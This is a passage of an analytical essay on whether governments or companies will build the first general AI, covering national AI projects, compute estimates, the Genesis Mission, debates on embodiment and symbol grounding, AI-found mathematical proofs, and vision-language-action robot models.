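| Parallel work | Several ways round each obstacle | Largely present, across rival companies |
| Fast feedback | Quick results from each experiment | Present for code and mathematics, weaker for robots and long projects |
| Behaviour of insiders | Laboratories that seek and attract far more money, or governments that turn nationalistic | Very clear for companies, partial for governments |

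Scaling laws are the closest thing to a formula for turning money into AI progress. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, falls as roughly the −0.05 power of the compute used in training, as long as developers divide that compute well between a larger network and more text. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. This regularity gave companies the confidence to spend far more on training. But the formula does not show how low the loss must be for a model to match a person, and it does not cover reinforcement learning. A government could therefore use it to schedule improvements in text prediction, but could not be sure of getting general AI by a set date.

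The behaviour of insiders has changed most. Levin and Maas doubted that the runway had arrived partly because no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most striking model of 2020, used an estimated $12 million of compute. Levin and Maas estimated that a sprint would cost about $80 billion a year, which they considered effectively beyond private means. Companies' investment in AI data centres has since risen well above that.

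Governments, like investors, can misjudge when a technology is ready for a large, concentrated effort. Levin and Maas class DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as a sprint that began too early, but they add that even if nine such attempts in ten fail, the possibility of the tenth is still worth taking seriously. On balance, their test for when a sprint could work is now mostly met, since large sums reliably produce more capable models. The roadmap is the weakest part, because people disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is general AI, which makes the goal less definite than detonating a bomb.

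Levin and Maas expected that once the runway arrived, each government would reason that its rival could sprint too, and would start at once to avoid losing. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both might prefer that neither raced. No government is publicly known to have begun such a sprint. One likely reason is that companies began first, and a government can buy or regulate their products without paying for the research. Another is the cost, since Levin and Maas defined a sprint as having ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. If a leading company spends $50 billion a year, even the low end of that range would cost about half the American defence budget.

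### The case for a state project

The best-known argument that the state will take charge anyway is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that AI will soon automate AI research and quickly produce systems far more capable than people. Such systems would determine military power, so no government would leave them to a start-up. Companies also could not protect their weights and research secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service, whereas a government could guard the work with military security. He also argued that only a government has a chain of command fit for such a weapon.

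Aschenbrenner imagined an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its large contractors than to one in which civil servants write the code. Companies would nominally volunteer, the leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would make the final decisions. In the terms used above, this is a merged project.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. It wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue. This was more modest than the name suggests, since the companies could still have chosen what to train, with the state as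 their customer and protector. Whether the state came first under such a programme would depend on whether the contracts gave it control of the weights.

State-run projects face serious objections about speed, talent and bureaucracy. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive for a similar project. Public procurement is rarely that fast, because officials have to hold competitions, answer challenges from losing bidders and wait for annual budgets. Emergency powers can remove much of this delay. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, but it had wartime authority and few rivals for its supplies, and Congress seems unlikely to grant similar authority without a war or a severe shock.

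State-run projects may find researchers harder to get than buildings. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. A contractor-run laboratory can pay above the civil-service scale, but nowhere near that much. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get a full security clearance. The Manhattan Project used foreign scientists, including a British team, so a government could change this rule. A merged project could avoid the pay problem by leaving researchers with their employers, but it might still lose people who would refuse to work in secret or for the government.

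Bureaucracy was a problem for Strategic Computing, which went through at least eight management schemes in ten years. A merged AI project would have the new difficulty of choosing among the companies' different chips, software and training methods. Choosing one set would put more compute behind a single model, but it would also end some of the parallel work that Levin and Maas count as a sign that money can buy progress.

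### What a national project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much faster a merged project could go. They assume that the American government starts the project, that it pools private companies' computing resources, and that it spends a share of GDP comparable to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They do not predict or recommend such a project.

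1. The Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4% of GDP, is now about $122 billion a year, and Apollo's 0.8% is about $244 billion. The calculation uses the larger figure for three years.
2. Hardware takes 80% of the money, or about $195 billion a year.
3. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision. That amount grows by 30% a year, so three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's. Together the chips can perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
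4. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At full speed the chips would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations.
5. In practice they average 40% of full speed, which leaves about 5.9 × 10²⁸.
6. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the speed, for a final figure of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the same calculation gives half as much. Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales and assuming that the project gets most of the AI chips in the United States. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and, by their figures, about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times the training run for xAI's Grok 3, the largest known when they wrote.

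They estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. The project could take over most of the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation planned for 2027, or requisition power near data centres already under construction, with the help of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put government orders first. The power figure may be too low because it relies partly on the 40% utilisation rate, and a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic usually draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. The real need could be about twice as high, a large part of the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects all American AI data centres to need in late 2027.

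Other assumptions are also optimistic: prices stay on trend despite the extra demand, political support holds, and no war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, interrupts supply. Berg and Ho acknowledge these problems and add that developers normally do smaller trial runs before a very large one. Buying more chips would not shorten that sequence much.

Company spending on AI has weakened the case for a state-run project of this kind. Epoch AI expected that spending to pass Apollo's share of GDP by the end of 2025. In July 2025, Berg and Ho found that the $244 billion a year they assumed for such a project was already in line with the trend in American companies' spending on Nvidia hardware. Most of the project's advantage would therefore come from pooling the companies' chips. They estimate that this alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, which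 is equivalent to about a year of progress.

The growth trend supports that figure. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's mid-2025 training run, a company would reach about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027 without a national project. Berg and Ho's 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about seven times larger, which at that growth rate is a lead of a little over a year. If the government left the companies separate and matched their spending dollar for dollar on its own chips, it would gain five months at best, and probably less, because chipmakers could not quickly double their output.

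A one-year gain could still matter a great deal if the leading system were improving quickly. But a merger that took a year to organise would cancel it. The estimate also relies on three years of spending through 2027, and no such project has started. A government that began now would have to take over companies' chips, since it could not buy enough new ones in time.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. The order, published in the Federal Register, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department and several of its laboratories grew out of that project.

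Through the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and influence of American research and engineering within ten years. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* reports that under the order, the government will build a platform that uses federal scientific data to train models and creates agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The American Science and Security Platform, as the department calls it, is meant to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets across the 17 national laboratories.

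The order had no defined budget and came amid heavy cuts to research grants, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. In March 2026, the department opened a $293 million call for proposals, and in July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put total federal commitments, from more than 15 agencies, above $5 billion. Some of this may not be new money for science. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

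Five billion dollars is a large sum for science, but only about 4% of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. At Epoch AI's figure of $29 billion per gigawatt, it would buy a data centre of about 170 megawatts, but the agencies are dividing it among many projects.

The Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis Mission projects from about 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). More companies take part as partners, 157 in all. The largest award is $60 million over three years for AI that would help build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added six small projects and 12 larger "Phase II" ones worth $159 million, and put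 the first-year total at 297.

The Phase II projects show that the mission mainly pays for scientific and engineering work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a "digital twin", a detailed computer simulation, of its experimental fusion machine. The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can learn from it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop software that runs and designs particle accelerators, and Fermilab, another national laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" in most of the places where officials had written "AI" in July. Researchers normally use that term for a system that far surpasses people at every mental task, which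 none of these projects is meant to build.

The mission does include one effort to train a broad model. In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will produce models for science with weights that anyone can download. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is meant to carry a computing task from plan to final report, using material scientists inherit, such as old Fortran programs, half-finished simulations and conflicting logs. It will train on reconstructions of such work, including the failures. People will approve decisions about safety, publication and the use of resources, and the model will not have free access to the department's systems.

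Arcee AI, a small American company, is building Genesis-Science-1 with the national laboratories. In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee commits to securing the compute, preparing the data and training the model from start to finish. The laboratories will supply scientific material, define tasks and check results. Judged by who directs the training and controls the weights, this is a partnership rather than a state-run project. The government will not have exclusive control of the weights, because they will be published. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion weights, of which it uses only some for each token. It is substantial, but not one of the most capable models.

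Open weights are attractive to the laboratories because scientists can keep one version of a model for years, adapt it to a narrow specialty and run it on their own machines. They can't be sure of any of this with a company's online service. The department has also made Reflection AI, another American developer of open models, a provider to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

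Larger companies contribute mainly products. In October, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, rival chipmaker AMD $500 million, and OpenAI $200 million. Credits let scientists use a company's models or machines without paying, but they don't give the government the models' weights. They also give researchers a reason to build their work around the donor's products.

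The Genesis Mission therefore applies AI to science rather than trying to build general AI. The White House seems to see it similarly. According to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, a White House science report acknowledges that a few companies have most of the frontier models and the engineering skill behind them, while government bodies hold much of the most valuable scientific data, equipment and expertise. The mission is meant to combine the two. Nuwer's *Darío Gil* (2026) reports that Gil has compared AI to the telescope and the microscope.

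The laboratories' own computers are too small for them to compete with the leading AI companies. El Capitan, the Lawrence Livermore machine that ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025, draws about 30 megawatts, roughly 3% of what OpenAI's Abilene site needs. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a much larger machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, but it is building the machine with Nvidia and the software company Oracle.

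The mission is more likely to be first with transformative AI than with general AI. One item on Karnofsky's checklist is AI that does everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology. Such a system would need experiments as well as text, and the Department of Energy has particle accelerators, X-ray sources and, increasingly, automated laboratories. If a company built a model good enough to direct that equipment, the first large effects could still come from a national laboratory.

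### State capacity in China and Europe

China has several state-backed laboratories that work on general AI, and one of them was briefly close to the world's leading developers. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by the science ministry and the city, presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison exaggerates Wu Dao's power because it used only some of its weights for each token. Some of the researchers behind it went on to lead private companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot. Those companies, along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, now make China's best-known models, and the state laboratories are more important for training researchers and sharing tools.

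Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to general AI. His institute is instead pursuing systems that learn from little data, as children do. In 2023 he urged the government to treat general AI like the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, under which China built nuclear weapons and launched its first satellite. If Zhu is right about the method, a modest state institute could reach general AI first without having the largest data centres. So far, nothing the institute has shown in public suggests that it is ahead.

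A Chinese project that followed the companies' method would have trouble getting enough chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI examined Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Compute for the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, so a gap of that size equals about 20 months of growth. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of power.

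The chip shortage gives Beijing a stronger reason than Washington has to merge its companies' efforts, because dividing scarce chips among a dozen developers leaves each with few. The government already plans where data centres should go. In 2022 it named Horinger one of ten national clusters, under a scheme to move computing work to regions with cheap power. But directing what companies train would require much more control than directing where they build, and a merged Chinese project would start with less compute than an American one. To finish first, it would probably need a more efficient method or help from foreign models.

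Europe plans to use public money to help pay for computers that others will use. At a summit in November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe would build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reports in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). At American construction costs, that would buy a little over one gigawatt in total, about as much as Abilene has on one site. This capacity would be of little use for a single record-breaking training run because it would be spread over seven sites.

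Von der Leyen estimated that Europe's wider goal of technological independence would cost €500 billion or more. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, with a focus on health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026). Companies and researchers would share the gigafactories, so if the first general AI were built in one, it would most likely belong to a tenant such as the French developer Mistral.

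## Does general intelligence need a body?

Companies lead in software, but that lead would matter much less if a program could not become generally intelligent without a body. The first general AI would then have to be a robot, whoever built it. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires understanding.
2. Understanding requires grounding, the link between a word or symbol and the thing it stands for.
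3. Grounding requires sensing the world and acting in it.

"Understanding" here can mean the ability to do what a person who understands a subject does, such as answer unfamiliar questions about it and notice mistakes. General intelligence requires this ability, but only experiments can show whether the ability depends on a body. "Understanding" can also mean that words have a meaning for the system itself. That may well require a link to the world, but it is unclear why general AI would need this kind of understanding, since most definitions of general AI are based only on what a system can do.

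### Three claims about bodies

People who say that intelligence depends on the physical world may be making any of these claims:

- A body is necessary. No system without one can become generally intelligent, however much data it has.
- A body helps learning. A system that acts and observes the results learns faster, or learns more, than one that only receives data.
- Data from the physical world is enough. A system can learn what it needs from video and other recordings, without a body of its own.

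A robot is guaranteed to come first only if general intelligence requires a body. If a body merely helps, a software company may be able to compensate with more text and compute. If recordings from cameras and sensors are enough, robots have no special advantage, though companies that own many of these devices might.

A classic experiment on kittens supports the claim that a body helps learning. Held and Hein (1963, *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*) kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to reach out a paw when someone lowered them towards a table, and to avoid an apparent drop. The riders learned neither until they had spent two days moving freely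 in the light. Seeing alone had not taught them to guide their movements, but these are bodily skills, so the experiment is poor evidence that an animal or a program has to move in order to reason.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols can have meaning that belongs to the system itself. He was writing about symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote rules for manipulating words and logical formulas. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese would find that each entry leads only to more characters. Harnad compared this search to a merry-go-round, as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts. The learner could match every character correctly, and convince an outsider, without knowing any Chinese. *A Primer on Computational Semantics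 for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes this to be the position of computers that process language, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) makes the comparison with a book, whose words have meaning only for its readers.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also describes Harnad's proposed solution. In this proposal, the senses first produce an "iconic" representation, which preserves the shape of what reaches them. The system then reduces this to a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and combining them produces the rest of the language. In Harnad's example, someone who has learned by sight what horses and stripes are can learn what "zebra" means from a description.

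This solution may need little contact with the world. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, 2016) treats dictionaries as networks in which each word points to the words it helps define, and finds that about 1% of the words are enough to define all the others. Under Harnad's argument, a system could therefore learn most of its vocabulary from text, as long as it learns a small set of words some other way.

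Researchers dispute whether the problem applies to language models at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was addressing only symbolic AI, whereas the philosopher John Searle meant his similar Chinese Room argument of 1980 to cover neural networks too. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls the problem ill-posed because it assumes that a system of symbols already exists and must then be connected to the world. A language model also has much more to learn from than Harnad's dictionary reader. It learns from words in use, in texts such as recipes and accident reports, and the patterns in that use depend partly on how the world is. Whether these patterns carry enough information is an empirical question.

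### Brooks and Moravec on what is hard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the more practical complaint that AI researchers had retreated into specialised problems such as planning and vision, hoping the pieces would one day fit together. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study, quotes a passage in which he argues that human-level intelligence is too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to divide it correctly.

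*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed building complete but simple creatures and gradually making them more capable. Brooks's robots had layers of control that each connected perception directly to action, with no central model of the world. Allen, an early robot, had one layer that kept it away from obstacles, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Brooks reported that such robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

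He argued from evolution that moving and perceiving are the hard part, because life spent most of 3.5 billion years developing the ability to move, perceive and survive, and only a tiny fraction of that time on expert knowledge. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, made the same point in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. People underestimate those skills because evolution has made them automatic.

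Moravec's observation, which supporters of embodiment often cite, suggests that general AI will come first as software. If movement is the hardest human ability to reproduce, a system without a body can skip it, and most definitions of general AI don't require movement.

Brooks had early critics. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. He suggested using operating systems and databases as environments, partly because software experiments are cheaper and easier to run. Today's software agents work in these kinds of environments. Brooks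 was right to distrust dividing intelligence into separate problems, since pretraining succeeded by training one network on one very broad task. However, that task was predicting text, which didn't require a robot.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller applied the worry about grounding to language models. They defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, and meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a system trained only on form, the marks or sounds of a language, cannot learn meaning even in principle.

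They illustrated the argument with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph over an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and, though it has never seen the islands, learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk well, but then the other speaker reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

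The story is more persuasive about the octopus than about language models, because the octopus has read only two people's messages. The trillions of tokens used to train a model include text about bears, sticks and what campers did with them. Bender and Koller's definition also does not imply that form contains no information about meaning. Someone who reads thousands of descriptions of an object can learn a lot about it without seeing it.

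In an appendix, Bender and Koller made a more testable claim. They asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They treated arithmetic as something outside language and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. Later models can do much harder arithmetic, but most of them don't strictly meet the definition of a pure language model, because their developers also train them with reinforcement learning and often on images.

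### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that thought needs senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in mid-air with his sight blocked and his limbs apart, who would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers grants that the example is imperfect because the man has senses but isn't using them.

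It seems conceivable to Chalmers that a machine without any senses could judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that whatever is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out, so he looks for theories that might rule out such a machine. Each theory has a weak and a strong version. For example, weak theories of embodiment hold that some thinking partly consists of bodily processes, and strong ones hold that all thinking does. Only a strong version would rule out the machine, and Chalmers finds that the evidence from psychology favours the weak ones.

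He accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. It arguably could not even think about water or Barack Obama as people do, because nothing would connect it to either. Language would remove many of these limits. A pure thinker that could also read and write might learn the name "Obama" from people whose use of it traces back to the man himself, and so come to think about him. On this view, text already provides an indirect link to the world.

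Chalmers argues only that language models' lack of senses is no reason to deny that they think, not that they do think. The argument is also limited as a guide to engineering, because a thinker without senses could be possible even if no known training method produces one. Finding out whether any method does would take evidence from actual models.

### What models learn about space from text

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the Llama 2 models, which Meta had trained on text alone, contain a map. They gave the models the names of about 40,000 places around the world and recorded the numbers inside the network as it processed the last token of each name. The largest model has 8,192 such numbers at each layer. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict each place's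 latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they had not used for fitting.

A probe this simple can extract a map that the model has already formed but can do little to create one. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe scored an R² of about 0.91 on the unused places, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average location. It did much worse on places within New York City.

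Part of the high score could come from recognising which country a name belongs to. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the fitting, predictions for that country became much less accurate but stayed better than chance. The model had therefore learned real but imprecise spatial structure from text.

Coordinates are also easier than sensations to learn from text, since people write them down. Colours and directions are a closer test. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues which found that a model trained on text about colours and directions arranged them internally in nearly the same pattern as a model also trained on images. In one of these studies, Patel and Pavlick drew small grids in text, showed GPT-3 what a word such as "left" meant in them, and found that it could work out some related words.

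Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images usually got equal or very similar scores when OpenAI tested them on exams, including law exams. He suggests that the image-trained version's small advantage could come from facts that were in the pictures but not in the text. If so, physical data helps because it adds information, and a company can collect that information without building a robot.

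### The mathematics of late 2026

AI systems settled two famous mathematical problems within about two weeks. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, rather than a conventional paper.

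The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the reasoning.

In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and mathematicians define a four-dimensional sphere the same way. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map matches every point of one with a point of the other and can be reversed without tearing. They are smoothly equivalent if at least one of these maps also has no corners or infinitely steep places in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What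 did Lean check?* (2026) uses *y* = *x*³ to show the difference. The curve is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero.

According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. The model found exceptions. To prove each one, it had to show that no smooth equivalence with the sphere exists. It did this with invariants, which are quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly equivalent. Lean has verified the proof for one exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

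Neither system has a body, so these results refute the claim that advanced reasoning requires one. The sphere result is especially relevant because Chalmers hesitated to extend his argument from arithmetic to geometry, where spatial thinking might depend on perception. The model evidently had enough for this result of what he calls a structural conception of space, which consists of mathematical relations rather than how space looks or feels. No human has seen a four-dimensional sphere either, though human mathematicians can draw on experience of three-dimensional ones.

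These proofs count against the argument whether or not Claude understood them, so a defender cannot rescue it by replying that the systems proved the theorems without understanding. If Claude understood the mathematics, understanding did not require a body. If it did not, then work at the highest level of mathematics did not require understanding, which weakens the first premise. Two criticisms of the proofs concern what people have gained from them, and leave open what Claude understands. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) holds that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs do neither. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said of the Riemann result that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

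People with bodies did contribute to these results. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes how he chose two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, before "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of the two sphere proofs follows a research programme that the mathematician Morrison (2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*) helped to develop. The models also learned mathematics from centuries of human writing. The results therefore show that a new system can get what it needs from people who have bodies, which is enough for software to come first, but they do not show that intelligence could arise in a world where nobody had ever had a body.

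The proofs do not show whether general intelligence needs data from the physical world. Claude accepts images as well as text, and nobody has repeated the work with a model trained without images.

### What the proofs leave open

Mathematics suits a system without a body unusually well. The whole problem can be written as text, a checker can test an answer exactly, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Harnad never doubted that machines could manipulate formal symbols, so his supporters can restrict their argument to thought about the physical world. They would then predict a gap in a software system's abilities, but no longer a barrier to advanced thinking in general.

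Williams raises the related possibility that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but "struggle to plan a wedding". Such a failure would show that mathematical ability does not carry over to messier work, but not that models need a body, since planning a wedding consists mostly of messages, budgets and lists.

Dexterity is a clearer gap. A person picking up a wet glass adjusts their grip within a fraction of a second if it starts to slip. A model could describe this perfectly and still drop the glass when controlling a robot hand. The proofs are no evidence either way about such skills, but Moravec's observation is a reason to expect AI to acquire them late.

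A system can learn some physical common sense from text. People write that glass breaks and ice is slippery, but they seldom write how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, or how a stuck drawer feels just before it gives. Video can show the cup tilting, but it can't directly capture how the drawer feels. That takes a touch sensor, which doesn't have to be on a robot because a person could wear it in a glove. A robot becomes most useful when the system has to learn from its own mistakes, as the kittens did.

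Chalmers also cites evidence that researchers can adapt text-trained models' internal representations to control a body with only brief further training. If that holds for difficult tasks, developers can train the software first and add the body later. Poor dexterity might still hold back transformative AI. Much of the world's full-time work in 2016 was physical, such as farming and building, so an AI that matched people at every mental task could still fail the labour item on Karnofsky's checklist.

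## Robots that learn, and whether they could lead

Most general-purpose robots that companies showed in 2026 run on software that began as a language model. Developers take a model that has learned a good deal about the world from text and pictures and train it further to control a robot. A robot could still be the first general AI, but only if physical training added something the software lacked.

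### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers traditionally program a factory robot for one job at a time, so an arm that welds car doors can do nothing else. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and outputs movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how their company, Physical Intelligence, built one:

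1. They started with a pretrained model that handles both images and text. This was Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion weights that Google lets anyone download.
2. People operated robots by remote control. Each recording pairs the camera images and the position of every joint with the command the operator gave at that moment. Annotators added descriptions such as "open the fridge door".
3. The developers attached a smaller network of 860 million weights, the "action expert", which reads the larger network's internal activity and outputs movements. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable, given the images and instructions that went with them.
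4. In use, the action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model prepares the next batch from fresh images.
5. A conventional controller turns each target position into force at the joints.

Training approximately maximises the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *c*), where *a* is the recorded series of movements, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, and *c* is the instruction and other context. Pretraining on text does the same, with the next token in place of *a*.

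So most of such a robot's general ability comes from software that existed before it. When someone asks for "the object I would use to eat soup", π0.7 can pick up a spoon largely because networks inside it had already learned from the web what spoons are for. Google released Gemma 3 about 13 months before π0.7 appeared.

The robot's model is also small, with about 5 billion weights, an eightieth as many as Arcee's largest model. This is partly because a robot can't pause mid-movement for a minute while a frontier model reasons. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to tolerate delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Developers therefore often use two models, a slower one that plans the job and a fast one that moves the limbs. If general AI first appeared in the planner, it would have come from software, and the robot would be incidental.

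A company could reverse this order by training one very large model on both text and physical experience from the start. That would cost as much as a frontier training run, plus the cost of the robots.

### What robots could do in 2026

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or on robots that are new to a task. In the most striking test, it folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who were also trying this for the first time on that robot, managed 80.6% by remote control. The model even changed its technique, gripping the cloth from straight above to suit the longer arms. But the operators were working through a clumsy machine, and people folding shirts with their own hands would hardly ever fail.

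Longer jobs were harder for π0.7. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The developers then used instructions like these to train a planner that produces them automatically. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are new to the model.

In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* relay the company's test results.

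| Task | Hardware | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Five-fingered hand | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Five-fingered hand | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Five-fingered hand | 40% |
| Use a dustpan | Five-fingered hand | 32% |
| Pick an object up from a shelf | Whole humanoid | 76% |
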